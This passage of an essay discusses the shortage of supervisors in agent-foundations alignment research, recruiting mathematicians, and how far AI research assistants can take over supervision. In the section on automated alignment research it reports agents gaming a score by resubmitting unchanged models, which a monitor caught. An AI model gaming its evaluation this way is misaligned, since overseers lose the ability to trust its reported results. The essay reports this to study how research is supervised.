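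They still need supervisors, so a programme that aims to produce more supervisors must first rely on existing ones. All four cohorts will be running at once in the first four days of December. If each had six fellows, there would be 24 in total, and they would need eight supervisors at three fellows per supervisor.

Iliad can find mentors because it draws on the broad field. PIBBSS described the residency's mentors as people with a record of connecting deep mathematics with experiments on neural networks, which fits Murfet much better than Abram Demski. The listed fellowship topics are simplicity theory, causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks. Abstractions and computational mechanics belong to the broad field as defined earlier, and work on causality could easily be relevant to agents, but the list doesn't include decision theory or embedded agency.

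### Weak judges and strong provers

Theoretical computer scientists have a more direct reason to be interested in alignment, because a person overseeing a very capable AI system is a weak checker dealing with a strong prover, a situation complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s.

Suppose somebody tells a colour-blind judge that the two balls she is holding are different colours. The judge puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the claimant will always know. If the balls are identical, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so the judge can check the claim by repeating the test, even though she can't see the colours.

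Procedures like this are called interactive proofs. Shafi Goldwasser, one of their inventors, lectured in Sydney on using them to build trust in machine learning, including ways to verify the output of language models. Debate between AI systems has the same structure, so a complexity theorist can start work on it with tools they already have, which is what Gietelink Oldenziel advised organisers to look for.

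The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project relies on this kind of match. It funds outside researchers and sets out problems by discipline, including complexity theory and learning theory. Lau, who helped to lead its learning theory call, can explain an alignment problem to learning theorists in their own terms, as MacDermott wanted the junior assistant to do. The call also reaches many academics at once, while MacDermott expected to approach them one at a time.

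The Alignment Research Center attracts similar people by the way it states its problems. It asks for methods that work in the worst case, the usual standard for an algorithm in theoretical computer science. It also asks whether translating an AI's knowledge for people must take longer than imitating a person, which is partly a question about computing time. A theorist can work on such a question without first settling what an agent is.

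This helps recruitment, but it means that the recruits will mostly stay out of agent foundations. Someone who proves a theorem about debate has helped alignment theory and will be able to supervise the next person who works on debate, but they will be little better at judging a new definition of a goal.

### Eight scientists who changed fields

The Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science, runs the Pivot Fellowship for established researchers who want to change fields. The fellowship pairs each of them with a mentor who is already senior in the new field. According to the Simons Foundation (2026), eight fellows presented their work at its annual meeting in April.

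Alan Dorsey's project is close to what recruiters of mathematicians hope for. He had spent his career on theoretical condensed matter physics, then moved to studying the atmosphere with physicist Brad Marston as his mentor. The mathematics that describes currents along the edge of certain materials also predicts waves trapped near the equator, so Dorsey could apply what he knew to a problem he had never studied.

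Other fellows took methods from the new field back to their old subject. Suckjoon Jun, a physicist and biologist, learned economics to study how cells allocate scarce resources. Wally Fulweiler learned data science and used it to classify coastal ecosystems, which she already studied. Both projects may be good science, but researchers who return to their old subject add little to the new field's supply of supervisors.

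The Pivot Fellowship has senior mentors teach professors, whereas Reverse MATS uses junior assistants. This difference matters most for agent foundations because the narrow field has only four people supervising anyone, while the fellowship's eight fellows had nine mentors. But a senior mentor can pass on unwritten knowledge that no junior assistant has. Jun's mentor, the economist Alberto Bisin, said that they had to get past differences in culture and technical language, even though both were experienced.

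Whether a theorist should spend scarce time on a professor depends on how likely the professor is to stay in agent foundations and supervise. A fellow who gets four hours a week from a theorist for ten weeks uses 40 hours. If 5% of fellows become supervisors, that is 800 hours per future supervisor. A professor who gets two hours a week for a 50-week year uses 100 hours, so recruiting professors is the better use of time if more than one in eight becomes a supervisor. Reverse MATS might cut the theorist's share to 20 hours, and then more than one in forty would be enough. All these inputs are illustrative, but they show how MacDermott's idea could be worth trying even if it fails very often.

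### Which of the five jobs can a new professor do?

A professor who is new to alignment can check a new researcher's arguments from the first day, probably better than most people in the field, but will find the other parts of supervising harder.

Professors are good at choosing problems in their own subject because they know which questions are ready to be worked on. In agent foundations, a supervisor must often decide whether a loose idea is worth defining at all. The newcomer studying the self-knowing agent, whose estimate of its own behaviour is a fixed point, has a theorem about several accurate estimates. A logician could tell her that the theorem is correct and easy, but could not easily say whether it matters which estimate the agent settles on.

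He also wouldn't know which approaches to it have failed. A junior assistant could find the published attempts, but neither would know about the ones nobody wrote up, so they might occasionally need an hour with Demski.

People disagree about how much help a professor needs to keep the work relevant to alignment. Ammann had seen researchers become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without connecting them to AI, and wanted a strong signal from alignment to guide their choices. A reader of the dialogue thought the field needed more people who just puzzle about agency, because nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are. The reader pointed to Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, whose open-ended work came before their theories. Another reader compared agent foundations with climate science. A climate scientist may choose a problem because it could help reduce climate change, and will occasionally check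 that it still could, but spends most days trying to understand the climate.

If the comparison with climate science is right, a professor needs a few conversations a year with someone who knows alignment, mostly when choosing problems, and one assistant could serve several professors. If Ammann is right, the assistant has to be there most weeks. Organisers could try both arrangements and ask a senior theorist to rate the resulting problems without knowing which arrangement produced them.

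A professor's recommendation carries weight with universities, which award posts and doctoral places, but MATS heard in its interviews that it carries less with alignment organisations. Lau's career suggests that it can come to carry more with them once the professor has a record in the field.

Professors can therefore do part of the work well and quickly, and a new recruit doesn't have to do all five jobs alone. In a large programme, a mathematician could check proofs while an experienced theorist works on definitions. If checking takes one of the three hours a week that the theorist spends reading each fellow's work, handing it over would cut her total from four hours per fellow to three and let her supervise four fellows instead of three. Pairing fellows on projects would increase her capacity by the same amount.

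### How long until recruits supervise?

Murfet was supervising alignment research within months of changing his mind. Alfred Harwood went from newcomer to co-leader at Dovetail in under two years, which shows that a recruit can reach the narrow field. However, he came as a junior researcher and joined Altair's existing programme.

We know about these cases because they succeeded. Murfet nearly left the email unanswered, and for each mathematician like Murfet there may have been thirty who never replied. A fair estimate of how often this recruitment works would need a list of everyone Gietelink Oldenziel, Iliad and others approached, with what each person was working on two years later. Organisers who recruit by personal contact probably have most of that list in their inboxes.

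### Old work under a new name

Academics might take alignment funding, call their existing research alignment, and carry on as before. They could do this in good faith, because almost any theorem about learning, information or games has some connection with AI, and a professor who has spent twenty years on a subject will naturally think it relevant to many problems. The funder would waste a grant, but the newcomers who joined the group to work on alignment would lose more.

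Singular learning theory is a useful test of whether mathematicians who move into alignment only relabel their existing research, because Murfet was studying the theory before he cared about alignment. The evidence suggests that he did more than relabel it. He first denied that the theory was useful for alignment, when he could have claimed a connection and asked for funding, and in early 2025 he left his university post to direct research at Timaeus. The group also tested the theory on real neural networks, where it might have failed. Timaeus admitted that successful predictions did not yet establish that the work would make AI safer, which people who had only relabelled their research would have had little reason to concede.

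A funder could cheaply check whether other recruits had changed their research. Two years after the grant, an alignment theorist would read the abstracts of a professor's papers from before and after it, with the dates and any mention of AI removed, and guess which ones came after. If the guesses were no better than chance, the work probably hadn't changed. The test would be unfair to someone whose old work was already relevant, so the funder should also ask whether other alignment researchers have found the results useful.

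The field could gain considerably, mainly because universities let people supervise for years. If each student spends six weeks of a 50-week year on onboarding, one professor with two doctoral students provides about 88 weeks of supervised research in the first year. A ten-week cohort of twelve fellows, enough to occupy all four narrow supervisors, provides 48 weeks after the same onboarding. The professor may be a weaker judge of agent foundations than Demski or Kosoy, but the supervision usually continues for two more years, and the field doesn't have to pay the professor's salary.

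These places exist only while the professor keeps the university post. When Murfet left Melbourne and became Timaeus's full-time research director, the university lost a mathematician who could take doctoral students into the subject. Timaeus has since started a fellowship for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to contribute without giving up their positions. The residency also let people keep their positions.

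An organiser who wanted supervisors for the narrow field would have to choose more carefully which subjects to recruit from. Logicians already study Löb's theorem, and game theorists already study agents that predict one another. A learning theorist would need only a few weeks to be able to read Kosoy's work on agents that learn under uncertainty. These people could do for embedded agency or decision theory what Murfet did for the geometry of neural networks, because their existing methods suit the problems. The organiser would need perhaps a dozen of them to agree, and someone junior and persistent to send follow-up emails.

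## Do AI research assistants reduce the need for supervisors?

A professor who is new to alignment can help most by checking proofs, and AI systems can now do some of this work. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, thinks they have gone this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher. If he is right, every fellow will soon be able to get expert help from AI with at least the mathematical part of what a supervisor does.

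### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it has not released. They form 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

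Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts have a proof in Lean. That is roughly 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have not been verified.

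Cheaper formal proofs could help fellows in agent foundations. OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours on their September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Lean version took only 17 more hours. A system that can formalise that proof in a day should manage the good regulator theorem, which Altair had found too expensive to have written in Lean, but small research groups can't yet use OpenAI's model.

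### A correct proof of the wrong statement

With a system like that, a fellow could send her supervisor only proofs that Lean had accepted. The supervisor would no longer have to check the steps, but would still have to check the theorem's statement.

Suppose the fellow wants to show that every competent agent contains a model of its environment. She asks an AI system to write the claim and its proof in Lean, and the formal definition of competence mistakenly requires a failure rate below zero. No agent meets that definition, so any claim about all such agents is true because there are none to contradict it, and Lean accepts the proof. The written draft may still give the sensible definition, in which case someone who reads only the draft will not notice the mistake.

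A milder mismatch has already occurred in the Navier–Stokes work. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably holds, but someone who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

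Mismatches are probably easier to miss in agent foundations, because the field's definitions are less settled than those of fluid flow. A fellow can catch the most obvious ones herself by asking for one agent that satisfies each definition and one that doesn't. The definition with the slip would fail this test.

Asking a second AI system for its opinion is a weaker check than Lean. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Her account, ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), doesn't establish whether ChatGPT was right, and an expert would have to read the paper to find out. She also says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

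### Six days on somebody else's question

The manuscripts are poor evidence about whether AI can choose research problems, because it isn't clear who chose these ones. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant. One had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

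There is better evidence about how AI systems handle an open-ended question once someone has given it to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents had six days per question, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' version as if reviewing it for the conference.

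The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents' first ideas were similar to the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or hand-made datasets, got weak results and dropped them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A supervisor would probably have told them that the tests were too weak to justify giving up.

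An AI reviewer never accepted any of the agents' drafts, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. But it listed the fatal problems among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. This kind of review is less useful than a supervisor who can tell which problems matter.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The result may also soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions, but Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet run their planned follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5. For agent foundations, though, the test was fairly generous, because the agents could run experiments to check whether an idea worked, which someone trying to define what a goal is usually can't do.

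### When there is a score to improve

AI agents do much better on alignment problems that come with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of small language models. They measured each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so an improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve on one test scored zero overall.

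Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

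Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can sometimes do without an experienced researcher's guidance.

But people had already done much of a supervisor's work. They had chosen the failures, picked the tests and built a monitor that caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Agent foundations has no score for whether a definition of a goal is good. If somebody invented one, the agents could be extremely useful, but inventing it would be a large part of the research.

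The experiment also suggests that AI could help with another of the supervisor's jobs, which is explaining which approaches have failed. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of earlier research, the share of the gap the agents closed on flattery fell from 29% to 21%. Removing the forum where agents posted their results lowered it from 23% to 17%. Each comparison rests on a single run, but a record of what others had tried seems to have helped. An AI assistant could find Demski's post on fixed points for the newcomer studying agents that know themselves, but, like a junior human assistant, it would miss attempts that nobody wrote up.

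An AI assistant also can't yet be trusted to keep a newcomer's work relevant to alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Researchers would then be confident that the next AI system was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if the AI were honest. A newcomer and an AI assistant could make the same kind of mistake together, as the eight newcomers did when they misread the good regulator theorem.

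### Who had the idea?

AI systems can't vouch for a newcomer, and they make it harder for others to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland regards this as unverified until other people can use the model and reproduce the results. If OpenAI's claim is even roughly true, a published theorem will soon be weak evidence that its author can do research.

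AI research assistants make it harder to judge theory fellows by their results, because the fellows' starter projects, which mostly build on published work, resemble the problems that AI handles best. A fellow who extends a theorem with AI help may have understood every step, or may have asked the AI one good question and tidied up the answer. Funders will have to rely even more on a supervisor who watched her work. Supervisors could set more open-ended projects, such as finding a definition, but those take more of their time.

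### Two predictions

Optimists predict that AI will take over the mathematics and much of the explaining, so each theorist can guide more people. Demski reports that Claude 4.8 took him past a tipping point, so that he can "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. AFFINE's organisers found Fable a large improvement on Opus 4.8 for technical mathematics. A student who works in mental health and runs interpretability experiments on a personal computer wrote that AI systems fill some of the gaps a mentor would, especially by giving fast feedback and summarising papers, but don't replace real mentorship.

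These reports are encouraging but provide little evidence. Demski was describing his own research, and he has the experience to notice when a plausible argument has gone wrong. His remark doesn't show that a newcomer would make the same progress, or that Demski can now supervise more newcomers.

AFFINE's organisers predict the opposite. They expect AI to improve fastest on well-specified problems whose answers are easy to verify, and much more slowly on problems that nobody has framed properly. They also think people find it very hard to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. Progress would then depend on the few people who understand the alignment problem well enough to ask the right questions. The shortage would shift from people who can prove things to people who can choose and judge problems, whom agent foundations already lacks.

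The organisers run a seminar meant to teach this skill, so they have a reason to think it will stay valuable. Still, most of the evidence from this year fits their view. The agents that could debug a computing cluster gave up on good ideas too early, and OpenAI's model produced hundreds of new theorems much more easily than people could read them. MATS's interviewees likewise said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad output. The speed of improvement could prove the organisers wrong. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test already proposed sensible hypotheses, and a later model may pursue them for longer.

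### Three fellows or six?

In the time-budget formula, the effect of AI help depends on how fellows use it. With the starting values, an AI system that checked everything perfectly would let a theorist supervise four fellows instead of three, the same gain as from a mathematician who took over the checking.

If the AI system also halved the time needed to follow each project, for example by writing good summaries, reading would fall from three hours a week per fellow to one, and the theorist could take six. But the same tools let fellows write more:

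| Situation | Hours of reading per fellow | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 3 | 3 |
| AI checks the fellow's work | 2 | 4 |
| AI also halves the time needed to follow the project | 1 | 6 |
| The same, but fellows bring twice as much to read | 2 | 4 |
| The same, but fellows bring three times as much | 3 | 3 |

Doubling the amount of text wipes out two-thirds of the gain, and tripling it wipes out all of it. Tripling is easy to imagine when a model can write a paper in an afternoon. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts on a subject he had chosen and knows well, and found seven relevant, or about one in four. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

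A supervisor could limit the number of results to review by asking each fellow to bring one claim a week, with a single page explaining in her own words why it matters and what would show it to be wrong. The fellow would then do the first round of judging, which is the skill she most needs to practise. The supervisor would miss some good results, because a beginner will sometimes choose the wrong claim to bring.

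Theorists may also spend the saved hours on work other than supervising fellows. Chen and colleagues report that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. A theorist with a list of well-defined lemmas might reasonably hand them to an AI system and read the results herself, instead of spending 40 hours guiding a fellow through one of them. She would get more research done this year but would not train anyone who could supervise others later.
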